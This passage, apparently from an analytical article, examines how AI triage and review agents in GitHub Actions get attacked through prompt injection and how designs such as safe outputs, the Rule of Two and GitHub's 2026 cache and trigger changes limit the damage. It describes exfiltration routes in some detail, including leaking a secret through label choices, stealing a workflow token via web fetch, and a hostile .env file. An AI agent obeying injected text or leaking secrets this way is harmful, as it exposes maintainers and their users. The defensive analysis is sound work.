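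GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes a newer kind of publishing token, which can submit a package version but can't publish it until a maintainer approves the release with two-factor authentication. If Cline's stolen token had been stage-only, the thief could not have released version 2.3.0 with it alone. But a stage-only token can still change which version npm installs by default, so a thief could perhaps get users to install an old release with known vulnerabilities.

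GitHub's Agentic Workflows, generally available since 28 October 2026, combine several of these ideas. A maintainer describes the task in ordinary language, and GitHub's tool turns the description into a workflow. The agent's job has read-only permissions. To add a label or post a comment, the agent writes a structured request. A separate job with the necessary permission then runs fixed code that checks the request against the maintainer's limits before carrying it out. Microsoft recommends this architecture for isolating untrusted text from where actions happen.

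These requests, which GitHub calls "safe outputs", are safe only if the checking code verifies everything the later action depends on. Checking is easy for a label from a fixed list and much harder for a free-text comment, which can contain a misleading link or an encoded secret.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Maintainers who don't want to redesign anything can start with a rule of thumb that Willison gives users, which is to avoid combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and an external channel that could carry the data out. An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all three, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

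Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta says that if a task needs all three properties, the agent shouldn't work autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does. Meta's last property is broader than Willison's because it also covers changing things, which can do harm even if the agent sends no data out.

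A typical issue triage agent processes untrusted input, has sensitive access and can act externally, all without supervision. It can't avoid untrusted input because triage requires it. Its sensitive access comes from its API key, its workflow token and whatever earlier steps left on disk. It acts externally by adding labels, running shell commands and printing to a public log.

The maintainer could try to remove external action. The agent would lose its shell and web tools, its output would stay out of the public log, and it would return only the name of a label. A separate job would check that name against a list of 32 permitted labels and apply it. In theory, the agent would then have only two properties.

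But a label on a public issue can still leak a secret. A choice among 32 labels carries 5 bits, and a secret of 40 letters and digits contains about 238 bits, so an attacker who could control the choice every time would need 48 issues to extract it. This method works like Meged's download counter but is slower, and a maintainer might well notice 48 odd issues. It requires the secret to stay the same from run to run, so it works on an API key but not on a workflow token, which GitHub replaces for every job. That is a good reason to prefer short-lived credentials, even when a thief could use them for a few minutes.

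So the maintainer should also remove the agent's access to credentials by keeping the API key in a proxy, configuring the checkout step not to save its token, and withholding permission to request identity tokens. An attacker who took complete control of the agent could still read the public issue and source code and choose a label.

Both rules describe what the agent can do, so they miss code that the harness runs before the model acts. In Gemini CLI's folder-trust flaw, a hostile `.env` file ran a program on the runner before the model received any input. That program could use the runner's own network connection, even if the maintainer of a review workflow had given the agent no way to communicate externally and considered the workflow safe. In its March roadmap, GitHub (2026) wrote that its hosted runners allowed unrestricted outbound traffic. If a job checks out a stranger's files, the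 maintainer has to apply the rule to the whole machine. The machine already has untrusted input and external communication, so it shouldn't hold any secrets.

A new session needs a clean disk as well as a fresh context window. Meta also treats a fresh context window as the start of a new session, but Codex's fallback search had one and could still load an instruction file that the earlier search had left in the shared workspace.

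Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram that marks every pair of properties as "Safe". That label is too generous, and Meta itself warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail. The documentation bot that Microsoft described didn't need private data to propose hostile markup. Whether the rule would have flagged the bot depends on whether a public repository counts as a "sensitive system", which the rule leaves unclear.

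### What GitHub changed in 2026

Some of the missing protections had to come from GitHub. Houwing (2026) recounts in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* that Khan showed in 2024 how a workflow with a read-only token and no secrets could poison a repository's cache. That December, attackers used the technique against Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision library. Its release workflow restored the poisoned files and built two releases containing a cryptocurrency miner.

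In June 2026, GitHub made its cache read-only for untrusted triggers. This change would probably have blocked the likely route to Cline's publishing token, because a job triggered by a stranger opening an issue could no longer save files to the cache for the nightly release to restore.

The restriction depends on the event that started the run. According to GitHub, pushes, scheduled runs and runs that somebody starts by hand or through the API keep full write access. A triage agent that runs every night on the day's new issues reads the same text from outsiders as one that runs immediately, but it can still write to the cache because outsiders can't trigger a scheduled run. The fix therefore contains a small trust handoff, because it grants write access based on how the run was started, even when the run processes text from outsiders.

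The `cache-mode` setting fills that gap for maintainers who use it. GitHub explained in its proposal that every run had automatically received the cache credential, whatever its `permissions` block contained, and named agent-driven workflows among the risks. The proposed values were `write`, `read` and `none`. *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk* (Gooding, 2026) reported the launch on 16 September. Maintainers can apply the setting to a whole workflow or to one job, so a nightly triage job can lose write access while the build job keeps it.

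The next day, GitHub made its workflow execution protections generally available after a preview that began in June. Administrators can now specify which accounts and events may start a workflow, even for a single workflow file (Smith, 2026, *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI*). These rules can't do much for a triage agent that strangers must be able to start, but they can protect the workflows around it. If Google had let only named maintainers start Gemini CLI's test workflow, GitHub would presumably have refused a run that an attacker tried to start with the triage job's token.

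Other changes concern `pull_request_target`, an event that runs the project's own workflow, with its secrets, when an outsider proposes code. Houwing writes that GitHub added it in 2020 so that maintainers could automatically label and comment on such proposals. If the workflow then checks out and runs the outsider's code, that code gets the secrets too. Version 7 of GitHub's checkout action, released in June, prevents common forms of this mistake (GitHub, 2026). GitHub also plans to block the event in all public repositories from December 2 unless a policy allows it (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). Agents that review outsiders' code should benefit, but the block doesn't affect workflows that start when somebody opens an issue, which is how many of the 2026 attacks began.

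GitHub's March roadmap also promised a firewall for outgoing traffic that would sit outside the runner, where an attacker with full control of the machine couldn't alter it. The firewall would stop a stolen secret from being sent directly to an attacker's server. It would not have stopped the Copilot attack, which sent the secret out in a commit to GitHub. It would have stopped the download counter only if the project had not put Hugging Face on its list of approved sites.

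### Meged's audit on an invented workflow

Meged ended the Black Hat talk with a method for finding such flaws before an attacker does:

1. List everything the product calls safe, such as "read-only", "restricted" or "pre-approved".
2. Find the component that acts on each label, and work out how much authority it has.
3. Look for a decision that one component makes and a more powerful component uses.
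4. Read the defaults in the program, because the documentation may not mention them.

Suppose a project runs an agent every night on the day's bug reports. For each report, the agent names the test that seems most relevant. A script checks that the answer is valid JSON and that the test's name is at most 80 characters long. Another job, whose token has write access to the code, runs the test and commits the result to a status page.

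A maintainer starting the audit would find the agent labeled "read-only", its answer "validated" and the nightly trigger "trusted". The maintainer relied on the "read-only" label when exposing the agent to strangers' text. The test job relies on the "validated" label, and GitHub's cache relies on the "trusted" label.

"Validated" is the most dangerous of these, since the test job can change the code. The script checks only that the answer is a short piece of text. If the test program accepts options and file paths where it expects a name, that check is not enough, because the answer may not name one of the project's own tests. Comparing the answer with a list of those tests would close the gap, and would keep working if the test program later gained new options.

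By default, the checkout step saved the agent's workflow token on disk, and the harness enabled a tool for fetching web pages. Although the agent was "read-only" in the sense its author meant, it could read the token and send it out in a URL. The scheduled run could also write to the cache. None of these defaults appears in the workflow file, but the maintainer can correct each one with a line or two.

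The audit works best on labels that someone has assigned. It might well have missed the debugging pipe in Depi's attack on Codex, which nobody seems to have considered. Reading the defaults can also take a long time when they are built into a program like Claude Code, and any update may change them.

### What the stronger fixes cost

Removing authority breaks things that relied on it. When Anthropic closed the App flaw in January, the Linux kernel project's AI reviews stopped working, and Google warned that enforcing allowlists might make workflows fail silently. GitHub's cache restriction is less disruptive, because a job that can no longer write to the cache logs a warning and continues without saving. To regain the lost speed, a maintainer may have to add another workflow that fills the cache. Some of GitHub's standard setup actions had no read-only mode for caching, so projects that wanted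 their agents to restore packages without saving any had to work around them.

Platforms often avoid this breakage by leaving existing users exposed. Houwing recounts that in 2022 GitHub added a setting to stop workflows from approving pull requests, but left approval enabled. In 2023 it made the default workflow token read-only for new organisations and repositories, but existing ones had to opt in. GitHub has been more willing to break workflows that use `pull_request_target`, though it postponed the block by a month and scheduled two trial outages of two hours each so that maintainers could see what would fail.

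Restricting an agent also makes it less useful. A labeller without tools can't read the source code to see which component a bug belongs to. Meta admits that its rule fits poorly where a background process needs all three properties and human approval would be disruptive or ineffective, which describes many build pipelines.

When a fix requires human approval, the work falls on maintainers, who are often volunteers. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) describes a safeguard from July that pauses certain runs in public repositories until an authorised collaborator approves them. Stage-only npm tokens require a maintainer to approve every release. Each approval itself becomes a trust label, and Meta lists a user blindly confirming a warning among the ways its own rule can fail.

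### Who should have prevented it

Vendors and researchers disagree about whose job these precautions are. Vendors can point to their warnings, such as Anthropic's about `allowed_non_write_users`. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes customers' security teams responsible for verifying whom an agent acts for and keeping its work within permitted bounds. This makes some sense, because a vendor can't see which secrets a project puts on its runner or which other jobs trust an issue's text. Willison, who doesn't usually defend vendors, also thinks they can't protect people who combine tools themselves.

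Researchers reply that most operators accept the defaults or copy an official example instead of making these choices. Pillar traced the vulnerable triage workflow to Google's example templates and best-practices page, which Lisichkin says led to its adoption well beyond Google. RyotaK made a similar complaint about Anthropic's example.

One reasonable way to divide the blame is by what a careful operator could have found out. Cline could have known that an unrestricted shell was dangerous in a workflow open to everyone. An operator who set a strict allowlist in Claude Code had no practical way to know that WebFetch would skip it for nearly a hundred sites. Copied examples fall somewhere between, but the vendor seems to bear more of the responsibility because it can correct the example for everyone who copies it later. Projects that have already copied it still have to learn of the flaw and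 fix their own copies.

Reading the warnings wasn't always enough, because Anthropic's documentation for a time described a block on Apps that the agent-mode code didn't apply.
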